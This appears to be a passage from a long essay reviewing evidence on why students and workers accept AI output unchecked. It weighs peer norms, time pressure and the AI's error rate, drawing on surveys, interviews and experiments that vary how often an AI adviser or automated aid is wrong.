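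People seem to know little about others' AI use even when they work closely together. Graf and colleagues studied 103 pairs of students who spent a month building a computer game in a shared codebase. Each student estimated how often their partner used AI for ten kinds of task. The rank correlation between these estimates and the partner's own report was only .34 midway through the project and .27 near the end. At the midpoint, students also systematically underestimated how often their partners had AI write an entire feature. A programmer's idea of how teammates handle an agent's code could be just as far off, since programmers don't see how carefully their colleagues read it.

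A mistaken belief about peers can still change what people do, but the evidence for this at Michigan comes from the interviews. One student had been afraid of becoming reliant on ChatGPT, but lost much of that fear after classmates told her how they used it, because they seemed to understand Python well. Another had worried about getting caught using AI, although the course allowed it, until someone at her table said, "It's fine, I'm just gonna use it."

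Both accounts are about adopting the tool. The first student took her classmates' example as evidence that it wouldn't harm her learning, and the second as evidence that nobody would punish her for using it. Neither said that her classmates had persuaded her the code was right, or that she checked it less because they did. The accounts are believable, but they come from volunteers recalling the course after it ended, and the researchers warn that people with strong opinions may have been more willing to take part.

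Padiyath and colleagues take a contrast with the computer science department as further support for the idea that social acceptance sustains use. The department's introductory courses treated submitting AI-generated solutions as an honour-code violation, and in a student newspaper's survey of 690 computer science students, 75% said they avoided AI on homework when they had no authorization to use it. But the two settings differed in their rules as well as their norms, and the rules may explain much of the difference in use. At Middlebury, 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI in a class that allowed it freely, and 13.4% in a class that banned it, though these figures measure only intentions.

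### Feeling over-reliant

In the anonymous survey, students also reported whether they had ever felt over-reliant on AI. Those who said yes scored 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale of self-efficacy at the end of the course than students with the same major and reported use who said no (standardized β = −.23, p = .006). When the analysis left out the over-reliance question, reported use showed no significant link with self-efficacy (β = .05, p = .56).

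In the regression that includes perceived over-reliance, students who used AI more had slightly higher self-efficacy (β = .16, p = .043). Among students who gave the same answer about over-reliance, then, heavier users were a little more confident. The null result appeared when the researchers left that question out, because this tendency roughly cancelled with the lower self-efficacy of students who felt over-reliant. Perhaps confident students can use AI a lot without feeling dependent on it, while anxious students feel over-reliant after using it a little.

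On that reading, low confidence produces the feeling. One interviewee described the reverse, saying that using ChatGPT had damaged her confidence and that she would "freak out" if someone gave her a coding test without it. The survey can't establish which causes which, but students who had declared AI use on the first two homework assignments already had lower self-efficacy in the third week, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (β = −.18, p = .009). Two assignments leave little time for AI to lower anyone's confidence, so it seems more likely that less confident students turned to AI sooner.

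The researchers then tested separately whether each of ten reasons for using AI was associated with feeling over-reliant. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive, they lowered the significance threshold from .05 to .005. They report that four reasons met the stricter threshold.

| Reason for using AI | Odds ratio for feeling over-reliant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
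| To improve programming skills | 4.73 | 2.03 to 11.02 |
| To avoid asking people for help | 3.70 | 1.62 to 8.44 |
| To generate usable code | 3.47 | 1.55 to 7.75 |
| To generate whole solutions | 2.20 | 0.98 to 4.99 |

An odds ratio of 3.70 means that the odds of having felt over-reliant were 3.7 times as high among students who used AI for that reason as among those who didn't. Using AI to debug or to explain concepts had no significant link to feeling over-reliant.

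The figures in the last row are inconsistent. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and implies a p-value of about .06, but the reported value is .005. One of the figures is presumably a misprint. If the interval is right, the link with generating whole solutions, the reason closest to handing the work over entirely, misses even the usual significance threshold. The strongest link is with wanting to improve one's skills, for example by asking for more efficient code, which would be odd if the measure captured careless acceptance.

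The interviewee who dreaded a test without ChatGPT used "over-reliance" to mean that she couldn't manage without the tool. A student can be that dependent on ChatGPT even if she has never accepted a wrong answer from it.

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, tested how well students' self-rated over-reliance on AI matches their behaviour. They gave 50 computing students 14 Python problems with advice from an AI assistant, and deliberately made the advice wrong on six of them. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong advice a student followed. Afterwards the students rated themselves on four statements, such as whether they had accepted suggestions without understanding them. The correlation between self-rating and behaviour was .355, so the self-ratings account for about 13% of the variation in how much wrong advice students followed.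 With 50 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about .1 and .6.

Students evidently have some insight into their own over-reliance, but not enough for a survey answer to replace measuring the behaviour. The Michigan question was probably an even weaker measure, because it asked for a single yes or no about a whole term, while the students in the experiment had just finished the task and rated specific habits. Pitts and colleagues also found that students who followed more wrong advice trusted the assistant more afterwards (r = .441) and were more satisfied with it (r = .348), so the students who over-rely most may be among the least likely to report a problem.

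Self-efficacy before the task had no significant correlation with following wrong advice, but participants with higher self-efficacy tended to reject less of the correct advice (r = −.308). If this pattern holds more widely, the Michigan link between low self-efficacy and perceived over-reliance is not good evidence that less confident students let more errors through. However, the experiment was small enough to miss a modest correlation.

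### After the first midterm

Students who had declared AI use on any of the first four homework assignments did slightly worse on the first midterm than those who hadn't (β = −.13, p = .046), controlling for major and third-week self-efficacy. Self-efficacy was a much stronger predictor (β = .37). On the second midterm, the association with AI use was close to zero (β = −.03, p = .67).

Padiyath and colleagues suggest that students noticed AI was hurting their exam performance and changed how they used it. That is possible, but chance would often produce a difference about as large as the one between the two coefficients. The group counted as users also changed between the exams. By the second midterm, it included anyone who had declared AI use on any of five homework assignments or a project, even a student who had tried ChatGPT once for regular expressions. Broadening the group would weaken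 the link even if nobody's habits had changed.

Results from other courses are mixed. *Does generative AI help in learning programming* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025) surveyed 231 students and found that those who reported more frequent chatbot use performed worse. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), where students also took the assessments without AI, found no difference in performance between groups with different habits of AI use. Struggling students may turn to AI for help, and none of these studies can distinguish that from AI harming their performance.

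The researchers report that, among the 77 students who scored below average on the first midterm, those who had used AI before that exam were less likely to declare using it before the second (t(76) = 2.137, p = .036). The test statistic implies a modest change, about a quarter of a standard deviation of the individual changes.

They report no comparable test for students who scored above average. If those students cut back as well, the poor mark wasn't the reason. They also don't explain how they made the two periods comparable. Students handed in four homework assignments before the first midterm and only one, plus a project, between the two exams, so a simple count of declarations could fall without any change in habits. But that one assignment was the homework on regular expressions, on which declared use rose across the class, so a real fall among weak scorers would have gone against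 the trend.

Two interviewees' accounts support the researchers' explanation. One had used ChatGPT to go over his mistakes on a practice exam, realized how many answers he didn't know, and decided to learn more by himself. Another had used it heavily at first, sensed that something was wrong, and started going to office hours instead.

These students learned that they couldn't program as well as they had thought. A bad mark in an exam without AI doesn't show whether the tool's answers were wrong, since ChatGPT could have written flawless homework for someone who then failed the midterm. Students' beliefs about its error rate, which determine checking under the reliability explanation, need not have changed. The response isn't obviously social either, although classmates comparing marks may have played some part. If the response is real, students adjusted their use of ChatGPT because it was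 hurting their learning, a harm that matters much less to a professional who reviews an agent's code to get it right.

### The missing error rate

Nobody recorded how often the AI was wrong on the Michigan homework, or how often students caught its errors. The students had access to both GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4, but the researchers didn't compare the two models' users, which might have shown whether people checked the weaker model more. Padiyath and colleagues write that students' decisions were "not solely driven by" what the models can do. They are probably right, but they had no measure of capability to compare with the social factors. They also conclude that career norms and perceived peer use "significantly influenced" students' engagement. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the regressions are correlational and may omit relevant variables, so the claim of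 influence depends on what ten students said.

Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, gave 37 programming students monitored access to ChatGPT during a coding exercise. Only 23 chose to use it, and most of those eventually asked it for a complete solution. Students often submitted generated code, learned from the submission that it was wrong, asked ChatGPT for a fix and submitted again. On a Michigan homework assignment, such a student's declaration would look the same as that of a student who had read and tested every line.

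The tools have also improved since 2023. Lepp and Kaimre ran five newer systems, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu (*Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, 2026). All five scored above the average student, and performance had improved noticeably on most tests since the previous year. The systems still occasionally wrote code that wouldn't compile and struggled with some of the course's more abstract topics.

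A student in 2023 therefore probably had more errors to find than one doing similar homework now. Repeating the Michigan surveys with current models, in the same course and under the same policy, would allow a rough comparison of reliance at two error rates, although norms will also have shifted. No one seems to have published such a repeat. The lead researcher's 2026 dissertation, listed on the University of Michigan's *aadarsh padiyath* page, is about critical consciousness in computing education.

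## Surveys and interviews with students and workers

The best evidence of social influence in the Michigan study came from ten interviews about a single course. Other researchers have asked students elsewhere and thousands of workers similar questions. Almost all of this research relies on self-reports, which are good evidence of the pressures people feel and the reasons they give for using AI, but weaker evidence of what causes reliance. Self-reports also can't include errors people never noticed.

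### Friends, deadlines and grades

For *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates, at a large public university in the United States between May and July 2025. They concluded that friends, teammates and other small peer groups set the working norms for AI, regardless of official policy. One student's professors completely disapproved of AI, but seeing friends get accurate answers from it encouraged the student to use it anyway. Peer groups could also discourage use. Many members of a hockey team were very careful with AI or avoided it because they knew that irresponsible use could get the whole team into trouble.

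Both students were talking mainly about adoption, but their peers influenced them in different ways. The friends' results were evidence about accuracy, so the first student may just have changed their estimate of how often AI is wrong, while the hockey players' caution had nothing to do with accuracy. The hockey case also complicates the earlier worked example, in which sharing the blame made each reviewer less careful. Sharing a penalty can reduce each person's loss, but a player who gets the team into trouble may also face angry teammates.

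Several students feared falling behind. One described a study session where somebody using ChatGPT was "racing ahead", which made the student feel competitive. Another said you had to assume that everybody used AI, even where the syllabus didn't allow it.

Deadlines and grades led students to use AI even when they thought it harmed their learning. They used it more towards the end of term. One student would upload a file and ask ChatGPT for the homework code when ten minutes were left and they still didn't understand the material. The same student spoke of trading learning for a good grade. Students were also more willing to give AI assignments worth few points and work for electives they didn't care about. They expected to lose little by doing so, like the Michigan student who skipped regular expressions. However, the students were explaining what they delegated, and they said much less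 about what they did with the result.

This conflict between what students do and what they think is good for them is common. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a December 2025 RAND survey of over 1,200 students, from middle school to college. In the survey, 62% used AI for homework help, up from 48% a few months earlier. And 67% agreed that using it for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% in February.

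When students in Fu and colleagues' study mentioned checking, they mostly described using AI to check their own work. Several wrote an assignment themselves and then had AI compare it with the marking criteria, or asked it whether their code was correct. A student who submits the work because AI found nothing wrong is relying on the absence of a warning, much as participants did in the 2017 prescribing experiment when the software gave no alert.

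All 23 participants used AI. The interviewers asked them about course structure, policies and peers, but no section of the interview plan covered how often the tools were wrong. The answers therefore show that students feel social and institutional pressure, but not that this pressure matters more to them than errors do.

The tools' limitations mattered more in an earlier study. For *The New Calculator*, Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities, starting in December 2023. Students followed unspoken rules about appropriate use because university guidelines were unclear and educators' messages inconsistent. But they also considered what the AI of the time did badly, had strategies for deciding when to rely on it, and thought about which skills they wanted to develop themselves. Norms and reliability both seem to have influenced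 these students, but the interviews don't show how much each contributed.

In Simkute and colleagues' account, guidelines and communication influence students' motives and self-imposed limits, which in turn influence how they use AI. They add that the influence probably also runs the other way, but they didn't explore this. For example, a student who gets a bad answer and warns the class would be changing the norm because of an error.

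### Own use and peers' use

When students hide their AI use, it is hard for anyone to know what the norm is. One of the students Fu and colleagues interviewed had seen many classmates dim their screens to the minimum when they switched to ChatGPT. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, most hid their use from classmates and instructors. Eight said they were comfortable disclosing it, but only to close friends or where others already used AI openly.

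People who hide their AI use from classmates may also hide it from researchers. This would be an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make oneself look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) calls this bias a pervasive threat to the validity of survey data. Anonymity helps only partly, because some people don't want to admit the behaviour even to themselves.

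To test whether students underreport their AI use, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and their peers' use. The idea is that people who won't admit to something will still attribute it to others. About 60% of students said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90% for their peers. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas added that the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

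Because everyone in the survey is also somebody's peer, the two figures should estimate the same quantity and not differ much on average, as the University of Chicago explains in its account of the study. To find out why they differed, the researchers showed the results to a second group of students, 98 undergraduates according to The Hechinger Report, and asked for explanations. Most pointed to shame or a fear of seeming unable to do the work. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap, and Imas guessed that the true rate of use was about 90%.

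The second group's answers are opinions about why other people answered as they did, so they can't prove the actual reason. Students may also overestimate their peers' use because they hear classmates talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, but don't notice the people who aren't using it. One respondent gave this explanation, and the researchers offer it as an alternative. Imas acknowledged that nobody can be sure of the true rate without records of what students do on their computers.

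The wording of the question could also have produced part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that the average student on campus used AI. If 60% of students used it and everyone knew this, they could all truthfully say that the average student did. The survey would then show 60% for own use and 100% for peers' use, even if no student was ashamed or mistaken. The figures for days per week avoid this problem, but comparing the most common answer for oneself with the median answer for peers may exaggerate the difference.

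Even with perfect wording, a gap between "my use" and "peers' use" has two possible sources. Let u be the true share of students who use AI, b the number of percentage points by which students under-report their own use, and m the number by which they overestimate their peers' use. Then

reported own use = u − b

perceived peer use = u + m

gap = b + m

The Chicago gap is 30 points. If under-reporting explains all of it, the true rate is 90%. If overestimation explains all of it, the true rate is 60%, and a mix of the two would put it somewhere in between. We can't tell from the survey alone which is right, and the same is true of the Michigan students' ratings of 3.5 for themselves and 4.3 for their classmates.

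A small gap doesn't show that students are honest and well informed either, because underreporting their own use and underestimating their peers' use can cancel out. In the Middlebury survey, where the gap was less than 4 points, students could have underreported their own use by 10 points and underestimated their peers' by about 6. The comparison is also loose, because students estimated how many peers used AI regularly, while the 61.6% figure it was compared with includes anyone who used it at least occasionally.

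Under-reporting causes a further problem for studies that correlate people's own use with what they believe about their peers. A student who thinks everybody uses AI has less reason to be ashamed of it, and so may be more willing to admit using it. Reported use would then rise with perceived peer use even if beliefs about peers had no effect on behaviour. *Generative AI in Higher Education* found that reported use ranged from 53% to 81% across groups of Middlebury students, and that groups with higher reported use also gave higher estimates of peer use. The researchers took this to mean that students infer norms from the people around them. That fits Fu and colleagues' account of peer groups, but students in some groups may instead be more open about using AI.

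People can believe that their peers use AI heavily without trusting its accuracy. In *Perceived Adoption, Calibrated Mistrust, and Career Anxiety*, Causio and Sheoran surveyed 119 people in February 2026 at a University of Pennsylvania event for students who build things with AI. About 81% estimated that their peers used chatbots daily or almost daily, but only 46% trusted AI-generated information to be accurate. These students were unusually keen on AI, and the researchers didn't ask how often they used it themselves or whether they checked its output.

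Imas expected the shame to fade, and students may already be more open. In a spring 2026 survey by Henricksen and Gallagher, 84% of students said they used generative AI at least once a week, according to *Research paper* (2026), a blog post about their work. It's not clear how much of the difference from Chicago's 60% is due to more use and how much to less embarrassment, and the two surveys probably covered different universities.

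### Workers who don't evaluate the output

Some surveys of workers ask about checking AI output as well as using it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Among employees, 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it.

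That figure combines 24% who said they did so rarely with 42% who said they did so sometimes, often or very often. It therefore counts someone who once used AI output without evaluating it the same as someone who never evaluates it. It also doesn't measure over-reliance, since much of the unevaluated output may have been right, or too trivial to be worth checking.

Fifty-six percent of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This is closer to a measure of over-reliance, but people can report only the mistakes they know about, so a team with good quality control may report more than a careless one. The researchers also warn that employees may have understated how carelessly they use AI, even though the survey was anonymous.

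Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that pressure to use AI contributes to what they call complacent use. Almost half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. As support, the researchers cite a correlation of .31 between strain at work and complacent use. But an overworked employee who doesn't care what colleagues do would also feel strain, and might skip checks to save time. Strain accounts for only about 10% of the variation in complacent use, and some of that association could arise because errors in unchecked output cause strain.

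Company rules seem to influence workers no more than syllabuses influence students. Employees who said their organization had banned generative AI were the most likely to upload sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools (67%), and those whose organization had no policy were the least likely (33%). The researchers conclude that bans may be ineffective. But some companies may have introduced a ban because employees were already uploading such material, in which case the ban didn't cause the uploads and may even have reduced them.

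The survey also gives some support to the reliability explanation. Employees' average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 between 2022 and 2024, with a meaningful decline in 10 of the 17 countries in both surveys. The researchers think employees had met errors and made-up content and adjusted their expectations. This is plausible, but the first survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so people were probably thinking of different tools. The share of employees who said their organization used AI also rose from 34% to 71%, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, so the later answers came from a much wider range of workplaces. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily lead to more checking.

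Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they had used it in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) explains that this critical thinking included verifying and refining the AI's responses.

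Workers who were more confident in AI checked its outputs less, as the reliability explanation predicts, since being confident in AI roughly means believing its error rate is low. But without a measured error rate for each task, the survey can't show whether these workers were wrong to check less. Their confidence may have come from colleagues, which would make the cause partly social, or from rarely checking and so rarely finding errors.

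The finding about self-confidence is harder to explain by the AI's reliability alone. A worker who knows the subject well is more likely to catch an error, which makes checking more worthwhile (a higher q in the checking rule) even if the AI is no less reliable. But people who are sure of their own abilities may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Lee and colleagues have only workers' own reports of how much thinking they did, and can't say how many errors it caught.

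### Employers that count AI use

Some employers now reward AI use directly, which makes career expectations more definite than they were for the Michigan students. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported in February that Meta was grading employees on how well they used AI, after telling them in 2025 to start documenting their "AI-driven impact".

Even without a formal policy, a company can also make employees feel watched and pressured to use AI by displaying usage figures that it says it ignores. Amazon told its staff that performance reviews would not count their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process and a common measure of usage. Several employees still told the Financial Times that they worried managers were looking at their token counts, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools, Fortune (2026) reported.

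An employee at Meta built a leaderboard, since taken down, that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token consumption. The total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per worker, which is far more text than anyone could read in a month. Token consumption is therefore a poor measure of human attention. It includes everything an AI system takes in as well as what it writes, so the figure doesn't mean that employees were approving hundreds of millions of words unread.

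According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software engineer at Microsoft admitted to "tokenmaxxing", or running up token use on purpose. The engineer wanted to avoid being seen as using too few tokens, not to top the company's leaderboard. This is clear evidence that visible metrics can change how much people use AI, but its implications for checking are less clear. An engineer could waste tokens on output that nobody uses, which wouldn't harm the product, or could have the AI review its own code several times, which might even catch some errors.

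Not all employers are moving in this direction. Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would evaluate AI use in performance reviews, but about a year later its chief executive said the company had dropped the idea (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). Accenture asked employees to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails and presentations because of the cost, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

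No published study seems to link this kind of tracking to less checking. A link is plausible, because a worker who gets credit for using AI and none for reading its output has a reason to spend less time reading. But a company could also grade how well people use AI by counting the faults that reach customers, which would encourage them to check. Testing this would require comparing error rates and checking before and after a company introduced such a metric, preferably with a similar group of employees it didn't apply to.

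Imas agreed that employees may exaggerate their AI use where employers want them to use it, which would reverse the bias he found among students. But few employers would reward someone for admitting to unchecked work, so an employee at such a company could overstate how much they use AI and understate how often they accept its output without checking it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in experiments that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of them for it, so workers at other companies have reason to hide that they use it at all.

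### Time pressure as the rival explanation

A shortage of time could explain much of what students and workers describe. A student with ten minutes left before a deadline can see the appeal of ChatGPT even if none of their friends use it. One student in Fu and colleagues' study said that with less stress they would spend more time on a problem before turning to AI, and another said they chose whatever was easy and got things done quickly. In the checking rule, a shortage of time makes each check more burdensome, regardless of what colleagues think or how often the AI is wrong.

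Time pressure explains changes over a term better than peer norms or error rates do. Students said they used AI more in the last weeks, when deadlines and exams came together. Their friends' approval and the AI's error rate probably hadn't changed much since the first week. Among workers, workload also explains the correlation between strain and complacent use more easily than norms do.

Norms explain some differences between groups better than time pressure does. The hockey players presumably had as many deadlines as other students, as well as training, but many used AI very carefully or not at all. One player's account of a team is weak evidence, but time pressure can't explain a case like this. The student who started using AI after seeing friends get accurate answers didn't mention a deadline.

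The two explanations are also hard to separate because peers can create time pressure. If everyone else in a study group finishes in an hour with ChatGPT, a student who works unaided feels slow, even though the deadline is the same. The same could happen to a programmer if colleagues approve agents' changes within minutes and a manager starts to treat that pace as normal. A survey would record this pressure as a heavy workload, although it began with peers' behavior.

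Access to AI can also create time pressure. One student said that AI encouraged procrastination, and described waiting until about 11 p.m. to look at a reading due at 11:59 because AI could summarize it quickly. Another started assignments later in the day for the same reason. These students could truthfully tell an interviewer that they used AI because they were short of time, but they were short of time partly because they had counted on AI to do the work.

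## Experiments that vary how often the machine is wrong

To test how accuracy affects reliance, experimenters give people machines that differ only in how often they are wrong. Surveys can't show how the same students or workers would have behaved with a more accurate tool. These experiments date back to the early 1990s, at first using simulated cockpits and lately language models. People generally rely less on a worse machine once they discover that it is worse, but they often don't discover it, and they may adjust too little or too much. There is also some evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

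### Advice from a model that is always wrong

The clearest evidence on language models comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first two experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

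On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers measured acceptance by recording whether the student switched to its answer. Students could question the adviser and think for themselves, but they weren't allowed to look anything up, so they couldn't do most of what a programmer would call checking.

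Some students learned the right answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
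| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied much more on the adviser that had been right. When they got none, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, even though the records were almost as different as they could be.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. In the third, the researchers assigned feedback at random and got the same pattern. They also made the test harder: the fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Students who switched gave up a right answer they already had, so they were over-relying even by the narrow definition, which counts only errors a person could have caught.

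These results rule out the strongest social claim, that error rates have no effect on reliance, because reliance changed with the adviser's record even though the social setting was the same for everyone. But they count just as much against the idea that the actual error rate affects people directly, because it had an effect only when students could learn about it.

Students without feedback still had some sense of how accurate the adviser was. In the second experiment, they rated the adviser that was always right as less often wrong (3.0 on a seven-point scale) than the one that was always wrong (4.0), but they followed both equally often on the fifth question. They could also judge some answers on their merits. In the first two experiments combined, students who disagreed with the adviser on the first question, before it had any record, switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was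 right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

Jones and colleagues had expected students to begin warily and defer to the adviser once it had proved itself. Instead, reliance started high and fell when feedback exposed errors. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser won over 56% of the students who disagreed with it on the first question and 35% on the fourth. (The rate was higher again on the fifth, probably because in that experiment it was the question students felt least sure of.)

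A programmer who hears within minutes that a change broke the website is like the students who got feedback, while one who approves a change whose fault shows up months later, or never, is closer to the students who got none. Agents' code can contain silent defects of this kind, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people's tests often failed to expose them.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told the model to persuade, which coding agents are not normally told to do. Persuasion mattered in the third experiment, where 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after seeing only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. Feedback also mattered when students saw only hints. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

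### Too small a response, or too large

Reliance can change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, depending on the group. Participants saw a summary of the results and then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

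Participants bid to use a tool, and a computer drew a random price. Those who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and the others went without it. Under these rules, people do best to bid exactly what they think using the tool is worth. If a tool succeeds 90% of the time and each success earns 50 cents, using it once is worth 45 cents on average.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of a chance at that success rate | Average bid |
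|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. But bids fell by only 6 cents from the best tool to the worst, while the value of the chance fell by 20 cents.

Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill would lower every bid. If those doubts took 40% off the tool's value, that would explain the 27-cent bid in the top row, but the bid in the bottom row should then have been 15 cents, not 21. Part of that 6-cent gap is reasonable, because ten attempts are a small sample and a sensible person would combine them with what they already believed about AI. Still, people seem to have treated a tool that failed half the time as only slightly worse than one that failed a tenth of the time.

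The bids measure adoption for each task. Participants never had to decide whether a finished diagram was right, so someone who paid for the worst tool might have checked its work very carefully.

People can also respond to errors too strongly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers predicting how well MBA students would do. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. Others saw how their own forecasts turned out, saw both, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

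The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

These participants knew more about the model's errors than those who had seen nothing, yet they made worse choices. They seem to have compared the model with a perfect forecaster, when they should have compared it with the human who would replace it. A programmer makes the same mistake by dropping an agent after one bad change and then writing buggier code by hand. Participants also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas a reviewer can accept the outputs that look sound and question the rest.

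Those studies are from 2015 and used simple statistical models. Newer evidence on language models suggests the opposite. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues gave students either a language model or another person as an adviser, with feedback. Students followed the language model 83% of the time and the person 65% of the time, and a good record raised that rate more for the model than for the person. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people today will abandon an AI system as soon as they see it fail. The result doesn't refute the earlier finding, though, because language models may argue better than students do, and nobody had to choose one adviser over the other.

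### Published and experienced error rates

A programmer can learn how often an agent is wrong from a published figure or from seeing its mistakes. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the accuracy they stated for a machine-learning model and the accuracy people then observed. Both affected people's trust in the model, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people observed.

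It makes sense for people to adjust a published error rate based on their own experience, but a short run can easily mislead them. An agent with a 5% error rate has about a 36% chance of making no errors in its first 20 changes. A programmer who had such a run would think the published rate too pessimistic, while one who found three errors in the first week would think it dishonest. Experience also leaves out any errors the programmer missed.

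First impressions of an aid may also last. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, varied the reliability of an automated aid over time while giving participants immediate feedback. The aid's initial reliability affected how much they trusted it. Trust then declined in both groups rather than rising and falling with the aid's reliability. Participants' performance did rise and fall with reliability, but it would have done so even if they had accepted every answer.

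In experiments using a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning with no number in it also reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. It found no detectable difference in people's willingness to follow an AI that raised false alarms and one that missed real cases.

Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people have neither a published error rate nor feedback, they judge a machine by whether it agrees with them, particularly on cases where they feel confident. This rule is reasonable, because an agent that contradicts something a programmer knows well is probably wrong. But it fails when the programmer and the agent make the same mistake, because the programmer then takes their agreement as evidence that the agent is reliable.

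A later study, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), found much less of this. The researchers asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. By switching between two equally accurate models that disagreed on hard cases, they could make the algorithm agree with a participant on nine, five or one of ten hard cases without changing its accuracy. In the next round, earlier agreement had virtually no effect on how often participants' answers matched the algorithm's. More agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only if they had received no feedback.

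The two findings are compatible. Fogliato and colleagues varied how often the algorithm agreed with participants on cases where participants were unsure, and when a person is guessing, disagreement is little evidence of who is wrong. They also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, so participants had less need to judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

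### When errors are rare

The best-known experiments on monitoring come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. For four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, participants were supposed to notice and fix it. The researchers measured how many of these misses participants caught.

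*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The system dealt with 14 of them in every block for a quarter of the participants, and with 9 for another quarter. For the remaining half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

At first, the groups did not differ significantly. Participants with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant system kept missing many. Over the whole experiment, the alternating system missed about 28% of malfunctions, the same as the average for the two constant systems, so the average error rate can't explain the gap. The researchers proposed that people who use an unchanging system form a fixed opinion of it early and stop examining it.

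In the last 20 minutes, the automatic system stopped working altogether. Participants who had used a constant system improved but never caught up with the others. They kept their habit of light monitoring after the conditions that produced it had ended.

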